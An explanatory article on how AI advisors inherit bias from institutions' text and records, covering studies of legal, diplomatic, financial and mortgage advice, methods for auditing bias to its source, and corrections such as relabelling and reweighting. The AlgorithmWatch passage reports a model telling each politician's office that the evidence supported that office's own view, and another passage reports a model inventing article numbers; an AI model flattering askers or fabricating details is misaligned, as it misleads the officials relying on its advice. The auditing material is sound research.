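The language of the prompt mattered much more than the nationality of the developer. In English, the Chinese models assumed American law even more often than the American models did. This looks like coverage bias rather than a preference for their home country's institutions. An answer that explains American unemployment insurance to someone in Germany doesn't imply that the American system is better, and it might be entirely correct for someone in Ohio.

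Instructing the models to give one answer makes the problem look worse than it usually is. Without that instruction, the American models assumed US rules in only 29.2% of their English answers, and mostly compared several countries or kept to general principles. The prompts were also bare phrases, while a real user might mention a city or a currency. But the mistake does happen in practice. Wang and Suresh cite a report of Canadian accountants correcting AI-generated tax guidance that had applied US rules.

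Wang and Suresh suggest that terms like "income tax" often appear near the names of American agencies in English text. They offer this only as a possible explanation, because their test can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, differences in translation, or hidden instructions that tailor answers to a user's location.

Models also default to American answers in languages other than English. *Location Not Found* (2026) asked models questions in many languages without naming a place. They gave US answers most often on subjects such as government and infrastructure, and least often on leisure and culture. The answers rarely mentioned that they were about the United States, so a user might not notice. Chatbots' answers about vaccination schedules showed the same default.

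### Reasons for Romanian laws

Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested whether chatbots could help Romanian legislators. They gave six models descriptions of 15 proposed changes to the law and asked for the most likely official justification. Another language model scored the 450 results against the real explanatory memoranda, from 1 to 5.

The models did best on procedural amendments and on laws that put European Union directives into effect, which averaged 4.53. They did worst on proposals with local political motives. One of these, which set aside money for a particular religious institution, scored 3.93. For such proposals, the models wrote plausible reasons that had little to do with the real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was especially good at finding the right kinds of argument, but it sometimes supported them with invented article numbers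 or wrong dates.

Lucau and Voicu conclude that the main risk to legislators is "contextual ignorance" rather than ideology, and attribute it to thin coverage of Romanian politics in the training data. This is plausible, since every EU country has to implement the same directives and the justifications are similar. But they didn't examine any training data, and a simpler explanation is that the reasons for funding one religious institution may depend on a local promise or a coalition deal, which an experienced lawyer from Bucharest might not guess from the text of the bill either.

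The difference between the two scores is also hard to interpret, because the judging model used only the top half of the scale, never giving less than 3, and tended to score longer answers higher.

More importantly, this test could hardly have detected a slant towards the government or the bill's sponsors. It treats the official memorandum as the correct answer, so a model that repeated the sponsors' arguments uncritically would get full marks. A legislator voting on the bill probably also needs to hear the arguments against it.

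### Advice to governments in a crisis

The best-known tests of foreign-policy advice come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about subjects such as border disputes and trade agreements. They varied the countries in each scenario to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models from 2024.

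When asked whether a country should use force, three of the models recommended it to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. When the question was about joining or keeping agreements, all seven recommended cooperation to each of the five countries more than 75% of the time. Russia, China and India were somewhat more likely than the other two to get uncooperative advice.

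CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a summary for policymakers, says the preference for cooperation is "likely rooted" in how often the training data discusses Western-led international institutions. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't search a corpus or retrain a model, and they could see the training data of few, if any, of the models they tested. Post-training that teaches chatbots to be agreeable could also make them favour cooperation. The summary states outright that the differences in advice about force reflect the training data, but gives no more evidence for that.

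Some of the results are hard to explain by training text alone. When there were three options, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models chose force at a 26% higher rate than the larger one, although Meta presumably trained both on much the same text. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* says that differences between models probably come from both training data and fine-tuning. That explanation is more likely to be right, but it is still untested.

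CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* found that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, gave more aggressive advice to the United States, the United Kingdom and France than to Russia and China, as the American models did. We can't tell from this result whether DeepSeek-V3 has a home-country slant. Its similarity to the American models could be evidence against one, but Chinese official writing tends to present China as peaceful, and a model that had absorbed that writing might well recommend restraint to China.

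The differences between countries may not reflect bias. In one published scenario, a country wants to reopen a border treaty, and the pairs of countries include the United States against Mexico and China against Russia. An adviser with no preference between the United States and China could still think it more dangerous to send troops against Russia than against Mexico. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare countries that face equally strong opponents. Jensen and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions have no correct answers, so the test can show that advice differs but not which advice is wrong.

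### Officials who say whom they work for

Governments already use chatbots for this kind of work, but it is hard to find out how they use them. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decisions, asked the German digital ministry about chatbot use by its minister, Karsten Wildberger. The ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his official role. Yet he had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts.

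AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (2026) also tested the sort of prompts that officials might write. In one, a policy analyst needs replies to two emails about regulating AI, from the offices of a centre-left and a centre-right politician. Both emails ask what the evidence most strongly supports. The model wrote to the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to the centre-right office that it favoured caution, each time with "Medium confidence".

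AlgorithmWatch says that changing the politician reversed the answer, but the two emails also expressed different opinions. The first said that the office supported strong regulation, and the second said that it worried about the burden on companies. The model may have responded to those opinions rather than to the names. In either case, it adapted its answer to the person asking, which isn't the same as favouring one institution's view.

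A second test changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that the foundation was unlikely to have made such an argument. This suggests that the model had learned something accurate about the foundation, but it used this information oddly, since many people would find an argument more convincing if it had persuaded an opponent.

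These are selected examples from small tests, and AlgorithmWatch says that similar changes sometimes had no effect. It doesn't trace any of the results to training text. It argues that officials shouldn't attribute bias only to training, because how they phrase a question also matters.

### Hints about who is asking

A chatbot's advice may also depend on how the user writes. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose age, sex and ethnicity were known. They placed each conversation before the same set of questions, so that the model would answer as if talking to that person, and compared the answers from Llama 3 and Qwen3.

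Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified for US government benefits, although the details that determined eligibility were the same. They also suggested lower starting salaries to non-white users than to white users, and the largest average difference was just over $400. On legal questions, Llama 3 gave favourable answers, such as that the user could refuse to let an employer track their phone, more often to women and non-binary people than to men.

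These are differences in how the models treat groups, rather than coverage bias or a slant towards an institution. Nobody has traced them to the records of benefit offices or courts, and the legal results give some reason to doubt such a link. Across demographic groups, the two models' legal biases tended to run in opposite directions (correlation −0.52), but they should have been similar if both models had inherited them from the same courts. The models' results did agree on benefits and women, so a common source is more plausible there.

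The average effects were small. For sex and ethnicity, they were roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds. An effect of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 52.5%. The researchers also chose the legal questions on which the models' answers were least certain, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer. The conversations differed in subject as well as style, and some people stated their identity outright, so subtle word choices may not explain the effects.

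### Religion in financial advice

In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to write short emails from a financial adviser to a client about buying shares, a house or life insurance. They described the adviser and the client as Christian, Muslim, Hindu or none of these, and collected 432 emails. Only 12% to 18% contained no religious language, depending on the model and the type of purchase.

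The prompt mentioned a religion in 15 of the 16 combinations, and when it didn't, the emails never did either. A prompt to write as a Muslim adviser to a Muslim client could reasonably be read as a request to use that detail. The emails to clients whose religion the prompt left out are more worrying. In 21 of 27 combinations of adviser's religion, purchase and model, the email appealed to the adviser's own faith as if the client shared it.

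The emails used terms from Islamic finance, such as "halal" and "Sharia-compliant", more often and more fluently than Hindu terms. The researchers attribute this to the training data containing more writing about Islamic finance, but they didn't test that explanation. If they are right, this is a good example of coverage bias. Islamic banks have a standard vocabulary for their products, which a model can easily reuse. These terms may also be relevant to many Muslims who want a mortgage, because Islamic law restricts interest. The study didn't measure whether clients of different religions got different recommendations, so it can't show that anyone received worse financial advice.

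### Mortgage decisions

US lenders have to report their reasons for turning down mortgage applicants, so researchers can compare a model's decisions with what lenders did. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 applications that lenders had rejected in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They showed each application to four small open models twice, once with the real neighbourhood's figures and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

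Three of the four models rejected the applications significantly more often with the original neighbourhood. The gap averaged 12.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1, 8.8 for a version of Llama adapted for finance, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5. Llama 3.1 rejected 54.7% of the applications in Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% when the same applicants appeared to be buying in white neighbourhoods. The fourth model, Mistral, had a gap of only 0.6 points but still gave more reasons for rejecting people in minority neighbourhoods.

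The reasons the models gave don't support the idea that they learned this from lenders. Agarwal and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to measure the overlap between the model's reasons and the lender's. If the lender gave one reason and the model gave that one and two others, the overlap would be 1/3. The averages were only 0.21 to 0.40. For most of the models, overlap was slightly lower with the real neighbourhood than with the white one, even though the lender had seen the real one, so the extra reasons were mostly not the lender's.

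Some of those reasons had no basis in the application. The finance model cited credit history more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the researchers had given it no credit information. Three of the models cited inadequate collateral more often there, while earlier research found that real lenders cite it less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants. That research grouped applicants by their own race rather than by neighbourhood, so the comparison is only suggestive.

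The models may have learned to associate minority neighbourhoods with financial trouble from other writing about housing, but nobody has tested this. They also weren't given applicants' credit scores or savings, which a real lender would have, so they may have relied more on the neighbourhood. Lenders had rejected every application in the sample, so the study didn't test whether the models would turn away people whom lenders accept.

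## How can an auditor trace a biased answer to its source?

An auditor is anyone who checks an AI advisor for bias, such as a regulator, a journalist or a member of the developer's staff. Anyone can question a chatbot and compare its answers, which is often enough to show that a bias exists but seldom reveals its source. Finding the source usually requires the training text, the model's weights or both. For a model that scores people, the auditor needs the institution's records and some information that the institution didn't produce.

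### Asking the same question twice

In a paired-prompt test, the auditor asks a model the same question twice with one detail changed, such as the patient's race or the language, and compares the answers. The auditor should first turn off web search, if possible, because a page the model just looked up could otherwise cause the difference.

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 200 questions about a government, each in the national language and in English. A judge who doesn't know which answer is which finds the national-language answer more favourable in 140 of the 200 pairs, or 70%. If the language made no difference, the figure should be about 50%. The margin of error is

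1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of pairs. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 76%. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation. If the result were 14 out of 20 pairs, the share would still be 70%, but the interval would run from about 50% to 90%.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 200 pairs come from 20 questions in ten wordings each, they contain less information than 200 independent pairs, because different wordings of a question tend to give similar results. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of pairs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of wordings per question and ρ is the correlation between results for the same question. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 pairs contain about as much information as 36 independent ones,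 and the interval widens to about 55% to 85%.

The auditor still needs several wordings of a prompt, because a single one can be badly misleading. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination, a model wrote ten passages for a policy, ten against it and ten neutral ones, all from differently worded prompts. The researchers then placed the neutral passages on a scale between the model's own arguments for and against. Differences between passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic accounted for 88% of the variation in where neutral passages fell.

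The researchers attribute this variation to the wording of the prompts, because it was just as large when they removed randomness from the models' word choice. Some of it is probably measurement error, since their scale ranked a passage supporting a policy above one opposing it only about 79% of the time. Even so, an auditor learns very little from asking one question in two languages.

A paired-prompt test also needs control questions on a subject where the auditor expects no slant, because a chatbot that is more favourable about everything in Chinese might just be more polite in that language. Suppose the national-language answer wins 53% of 200 control pairs. The gap between 70% and 53% is 17 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so the slant is specific to the government. The auditor should also choose the questions and subjects in advance, because someone who tests 20 subjects should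 expect about one to look biased by chance.

Comparing models from different companies can give a first hint about the source of a bias. Amayuelas and colleagues found that they could predict each model's pattern across languages and topics fairly well from the average of the other ten (correlation 0.61). The models came from nine developers, so a single company's post-training is unlikely to explain the shared pattern. The models may have learned it from the same web text, but it could also come from the translated prompts, which were the same for every model. For example, a phrase that is slightly loaded in Greek would affect every model's answers.

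### Using a model as the judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, so auditors often use a language model to judge which answer is more favourable. The model's verdict can depend on the language the answers are written in. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, gave four models 419 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better. When Yin translated the pairs into Chinese or a mixture of Chinese and English, 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts changed.

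Yin also showed the judges a good answer alongside its translation. They usually called this a tie, but Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the Chinese version 15.0% of the time and the English version 2.6%. Other judges may favor English. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that when the question wasn't in English, some models almost always preferred English answers, while others almost always preferred answers in the question's language.

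A judge should therefore never compare a Chinese answer directly with an English one. Waight and colleagues translated each answer into the other language and had their model judges compare every pair twice, once entirely in Chinese and once entirely in English. Each answer was translated in one of the two comparisons, so any tendency for translations to sound colder should cancel out. This method doesn't help if a translation changes an answer's meaning.

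Judge models also differ in how strict they are. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models grade the same pairs of passages, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. But the models agreed on which topics were worst and which side the passages favoured, so an auditor can put more trust in a comparison between topics than in an overall rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of the answers and using their labels to correct the model's figure. Suppose the judge picks the Chinese answer in 95% of the pairs where people pick it, and in 20% of the pairs where people pick the English one. The corrected share is

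(observed share − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20)

The correction changes an observed 70% to about 67%, which hardly matters, but it changes an observed 57.5% (115 out of 200) to exactly 50%. Without it, the auditor would have reported a statistically significant slant (the uncorrected interval runs from about 51% to 64%) that came entirely from the judge's errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this can happen whenever two sides are nearly tied. The correction also widens the margin of error, because the 95% and 20% are themselves estimates from a limited sample.

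### Testing what a model has memorised

In a completion test, the auditor asks a model to finish an institution's distinctive phrases, as Waight and colleagues did with phrases from Chinese state media. This can show whether the model has learned the wording even if the company won't disclose its training data. Waight and colleagues accepted near-copies, which they identified by edit distance, the number of characters one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's ending into the original. The distance had to be less than 40% of the ending's length, so a 30-character ending could need up to 11 changes.

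To allow for lucky guesses, the auditor should also test phrases that the institution first used after the model's training ended.

A successful completion doesn't identify the document that the model learned from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete. They deleted those passages from the training data and retrained the models. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages, sometimes because near-copies or shorter fragments remained, and sometimes because the passage followed a simple pattern such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Similarly, the model in Bordt and Pawelczyk's *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) completed 74.4% of the test passages,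 although none had appeared word for word in its training data.

If a model completes a ministry's phrases, it probably learned from the ministry's text or something very like it, though the developer may never have used the ministry's website. Where the developer got the text matters little for inherited bias, because the wording still started with the ministry. It would matter much more in a dispute over whether the developer copied a particular article.

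A failed completion is weak evidence that the text was absent, because models memorise only a small part of what they read.

### Searching an open corpus

If the corpus is public, the auditor can search it for the institution's text. The easiest way is to count documents by web address, but this can miss most of the relevant ones. In CulturaX, the open corpus that Waight and colleagues searched, 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched state-coordinated media, and 1.65% came from Chinese government or court addresses. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so at most about 0.2% of the Chinese documents could be in both groups. An auditor who counted addresses would have got nearly the same figure from mostly different documents.

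A second way is to search the training data for exact wording from the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The tool searches all 3.2 billion training documents, including those used in post-training, in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

OLMoTrace finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear in the training data, keeps those with the rarest wording (about 23 in an average answer), and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The search is fast because the developers have sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, like words in a dictionary. To find a phrase, the software compares it with the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain it, and repeats with the other half. Even with 4.6 trillion tokens,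 this takes only about 42 steps.

With such a tool, an auditor could quickly see that a chatbot's praise for a ministry repeats a press release. But Liu and colleagues say users shouldn't treat the matching documents as the cause of the answer. The same words may appear in thousands of other documents, and the tool then shows ten at random. The model may also have learned the opinion from text that uses different words.

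Exact search also works badly on edited copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method, because each new name broke a long match into short ones that many documents shared. A newspaper's light rewrite of a press release would presumably cause the same problem.

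To find partial copies, the auditor can compare documents by their five-word sequences. Cosine similarity measures the overlap, and if no sequence repeats within a document it is

shared sequences / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of sequences in the two documents. If each has 100 and they share 20, the similarity is 20 / √(100 × 100), or 0.2. Waight and colleagues counted documents as a match at 0.2 or above, after checking by hand that this was a sensible cut-off.

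A fixed cut-off will miss some copies on very long pages. If a page with 3,600 sequences reproduces all 100 sequences of an article, the similarity is only 100 / √(100 × 3,600), or about 0.17. Stock phrases can also make two documents match when neither copied the other. The auditor can estimate how often this happens by searching the corpus for matches to articles published after it was collected, since nothing in the corpus can have copied them.

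Even a perfect word count shows only that the model had a chance to learn from the text. Counts can also suggest the wrong direction, as they often did in Soetan's audit of a medical model.

### Changing an open model's training

If the developer has published the model at several stages, the auditor can test it before and after post-training. A slant present before post-training must have come at least partly from pretraining. If the slant appears only afterwards, post-training probably caused it, though it may instead have brought out a tendency that the test of the pretrained model missed. Pretrained models don't reliably answer questions, so comparing the probabilities they give to favourable and unfavourable continuations usually works better.

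An auditor can also swap the post-training data of two models and see whether the bias moves with it, as Itzhak and colleagues did for cognitive biases. This works best when the two models start with opposite biases. For example, after their usual post-training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50 on one measure of how much a believable conclusion affects a model's judgement of an argument. If both had scored 0.50, the swap would not have shown where that bias came from. The auditor should also train each version several times, because two training runs on identical data can produce somewhat different biases.

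The most direct way to test whether a particular institution's text biases a model is to train one copy of the model further on that text and another on matched control texts. Waight and colleagues did this with Chinese state news. They also saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents to see how the effect changed with the amount of text.

Such experiments add the text at the end of pretraining, when it has more influence than it would earlier. Bordt and Pawelczyk's approach could largely avoid this problem. They ran ten experiments at once by changing 1.8% of the data across a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. They reproduced the results of five earlier studies, and a separate test found that the ten experiments hardly affected one another.

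None of the ten concerned institutional bias, but an auditor could use the same method to add text from several institutions in realistic amounts. However, a ministry's text and its critics' text would probably interact, so the auditor would have to test them in separate runs.

### Estimating the influence of each document

Ideally, an auditor would remove one document from the corpus, retrain the model and see how the answer changed. Doing this for billions of documents is impossible, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result. These rely on gradients, which describe how to change each weight to make a piece of text more probable.

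Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model has only two weights. Making its favourable answer about a ministry more probable would mean moving them in the direction (1, 2). Training on a press release moves them in the direction (2, 4), and training on a recipe moves them in the direction (2, −1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 for the press release and 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0 for the recipe. The press release therefore gets the credit for the answer. The full formula is

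influence = *g*_answerᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_document

where each *g* is a gradient and *H* describes how the model's average loss curves as its weights change. *H* is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. To test facts such as which city is the capital of Poland, they trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that mentioned both the city and the country, or some of those that mentioned only one. For the facts that only the first model knew, they checked whether the influence estimates picked out the removed sentences.

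On average, those sentences scored higher than others. But among the ten top-ranked sentences for a fact, at most 35% were of the right kind, and at most 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. The methods did better on some points of grammar, reaching 86% for one construction, but they reached only 30% for another, on which ordinary word-matching software scored 100%.

For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only the city or only the country, and 22% were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Some of these may still have helped the model answer, since it can guess a capital partly because the city's name is common. But an auditor who asked why a chatbot praised a ministry might similarly get a list of pages that merely name it. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame".

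Results at larger scale are also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a test on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates were only weakly related to the actual effect of removing documents or giving them more weight.

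Some newer methods look better. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow a training run step by step. They compared the estimated ranking of training examples with the true one, where a correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model in post-training, an existing method scored 0.16 to 0.33. They raised this to between 0.28 and 0.67 by accounting for the procedure that developers use to update the weights. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports strong agreement between another new method and retraining.

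The choice of method can also determine which documents appear responsible for a biased answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately with each other, while those that used different kinds agreed little, and their level of agreement depended on the task. An auditor who tried several methods could easily find one that implicated the documents they already suspected, so it is best to choose the method before seeing any results.

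For now, influence estimates are more useful for identifying training data that may have caused a biased answer than for proving that it did. The auditor can then remove that data and retrain a small model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Sindlinger et al., 2026) did this for grammar and reports that removing the most influential sentences did more damage than removing the same number at random. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU. An auditor of institutional bias should remove all of an institution's documents together, because deleting one press release out of thousands will probably have no visible effect.

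### Checking institutional records

With a model that scores people, the difficult part is finding out what the institution's records leave out.

The auditor should start with the label. If it is a proxy, such as cost used in place of illness, the auditor can check it against an independent measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the care-management software. Inviting a random sample of patients for blood tests would avoid relying on the hospital's choices about whom to test.

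Next, the auditor can compare the people in the records with the people the model will be used on. Suppose 10% of a city's adults speak little English, but only 4% of the adults in a clinic's records do, which is 0.4 times the expected rate. They may be avoiding the clinic or may be younger and healthier, so the auditor should compare people of the same age before drawing a conclusion. For police records, the auditor should compare the people recorded with everyone who commits the offence rather than with all residents.

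The auditor also has to consider people whose outcomes are unknown. Suppose a bank lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of them fail to repay. From these records alone, the auditor can tell only that the failure rate for all 1,000 applicants would have been between 6%, if all 400 rejected applicants had repaid, and 46%, if none of them had.

A small experiment can greatly narrow the range of possible default rates. If the bank lends to 50 of the 400 rejected applicants, chosen at random, and ten fail to repay, the best estimate of the rejected group's default rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 31%. The estimate for all 1,000 applicants is then 14%, with a range of roughly 10% to 18%. If the bank refuses to run the experiment, the auditor should report the full range of 6% to 46% rather than assume that rejected applicants would repay at the same rate as accepted ones.

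### From complaint to conclusion

Suppose a consumer group complains that a chatbot is too kind to the national energy regulator when people ask about a price rise in the national language. The company doesn't disclose its training data. An audit might go like this, with invented results:

| Step | Result | False conclusion to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again with web search turned off | The answer is still favourable | The slant must come from training. (Hidden instructions from the company could also cause it.) |
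| Ask 200 questions in the national language and English, with controls about foreign regulators | The national-language answer is more favourable in 70% of pairs, against 52% for the controls | The English answer is the accurate one |
| Test whether the chatbot can complete the regulator's phrases | It completes 6%, against 1% for phrases first used after its training ended | These phrases caused the favourable answers |
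| Search an open corpus in the national language | 30% of documents about the price rise share the regulator's wording | The company's own corpus has the same share |
| Test an open model before and after post-training | The slant is already there before post-training | The chatbot acquired its slant at the same stage |
| Train an open model further on the regulator's text, and a second copy on matched news articles | The regulator's text makes the answers more favourable than the news articles do | The effect in the chatbot is just as large |

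The auditor could reasonably conclude from these results that the chatbot favours the regulator more in the national language, that it has learned the regulator's wording, and that text of this kind can cause such a slant. The regulator's text is therefore a likely cause, but the auditor couldn't tell how much of the slant it explains. The auditor would also need independent facts about the price rise to judge whether the favourable answers are wrong.

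Other results could be just as easy to misread. If the chatbot completed none of the phrases, it might still have learned from paraphrases. If the open model became slanted only after post-training, that would point to its developer's examples or raters, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot's developer had made the same choices.

An outside auditor can't learn which documents the chatbot trained on, or how often the company repeated each one, unless the company discloses this voluntarily or because the law requires it. The auditor also can't test the model as it was before post-training or read the raters' instructions. The company may replace the model without notice, so the auditor should record the version and date of every answer.

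Only the company could retrain the chatbot without the regulator's text, and that would probably cost too much. It would be cheaper for the company to train two small models on its real corpus, one with the text and one without, and let the auditor compare their answers.

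## What corrects inherited bias, and what does it cost?

Several corrections for inherited bias have worked in tests, but nearly all of them require someone to decide what an unbiased result would look like. That decision is fairly easy when the advisor predicts illness, but much harder when it describes a government.

### Predicting something else

Changing the label, the outcome a model is trained to predict, is often the easiest correction. The manufacturer of the care-management software replaced cost with a combined measure of health and cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Before the change, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Afterward, they had 7,758 more.

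Relabelling has a cost if the institution also cares about the old label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* measured this cost by training three models on the same patients. The table shows what share of all costs and illness each model's top 3% of patients accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black:

| Label | Total costs | Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
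|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

If a hospital switched from choosing patients by total cost to choosing them by chronic conditions, the patients it enrolled would account for less of its total spending but almost as much of its spending on emergencies and hospital stays. These programmes mainly aim to prevent emergencies, so it seems the hospital would lose little by switching.

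But the new label comes from medical records, so people who seldom see a doctor would still rank too low. Relabelling also works only if the institution has recorded a better measure, and police forces usually haven't.

### Removing inputs linked to race

Developers often try to remove any input that reveals a person's group. Leaving out race may achieve little, since the care-management software never used it and was still biased. In *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) went further with ResourceRouter, a program that recommends police patrols. They measured how strongly each input correlated with an area's racial make-up and how much it contributed to the predictions. They then removed the inputs that were too high on both measures, retrained the model and repeated the process. They most often removed the poverty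 rate, the share of rented homes and household income.

The researchers report that accuracy didn't change significantly at any of four police agencies, though one sentence in the paper contradicts this, probably by mistake. Accuracy here means agreement with recorded crime, so a model that stays accurate may also keep any skew in the records. The researchers checked which inputs remained, but not whether patrols became more evenly spread between racial groups. They cite an earlier study that forced patrols to match the population and found a loss of accuracy. Two of the researchers work for SoundThinking, which sells the software.

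Removing one input often made related inputs much more important to the model. This suggests that the inputs partly duplicated each other, so a combination of the remaining ones might still reveal an area's racial make-up.

### Discounting what patrols find

Patrols find more crime in the places they visit most, which can trap a model in a feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by keeping each discovered crime with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went elsewhere.

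Suppose police send 90 patrols to area A and 10 to area B, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime. On average, they find nine crimes in A and one in B. If they keep 10% of the discoveries in A and 90% of those in B, they add 0.9 of a crime to each area's records, which correctly suggests that the areas have equal crime rates. In general, the expected numbers kept are

A: *p*_A λ_A × *p*_B  B: *p*_B λ_B × *p*_A

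where *p* is an area's share of patrols and λ is the chance that a patrol there finds a crime. The patrol shares are the same in both products, so the ratio between the areas is λ_A to λ_B.

In this example, the correction discards 82% of the police's discoveries. The police could instead keep every discovery and divide each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 9/0.9 = 10 for A and 1/0.1 = 10 for B. But the estimate for B would then be very unreliable, because it would depend on a single discovery.

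When Ensign and colleagues applied their correction to PredPol's algorithm in a simulation of Oakland, the share of patrols fluctuated around the right figure instead of drifting further from it. The correction discounts crimes that police discover themselves but not crimes that residents report, so the police have to record how they learned of each crime.

The method assumes that patrols are equally good at noticing crime everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulated patrols in Baltimore, points out that detection may also depend on the software's risk rating for an area. If officers search harder in areas rated as risky, counting patrols will correct too little. Ensign and colleagues also warn that their solution might fail if residents of some areas report less crime than others.

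### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check model shows how a correction can succeed in tests and then fail in use. The city began designing it in 2019 to flag welfare applications that might contain serious errors. Caseworkers were already doing this by hand, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a higher share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

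Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's code and designed tests that the city ran on its own data. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds interviews with the people involved.

The city took many of the precautions that experts recommend. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The model let staff see how each fact affected the score. The city also consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, and both approved.

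The training data was weaker. It came from 3,400 past investigations, so it included only people whom the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of the cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the people it flagged, who faced no consequences. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The caseworkers had the opposite biases, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

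To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, so that some cases counted for more than others. Suppose the data contains 100 Western applicants, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy. If nationality made no difference, there would be 50 in each group. A standard method multiplies each case by the expected number divided by the actual number:

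| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50/60 = 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 50/60 = 0.83 | 50/40 = 1.25 |

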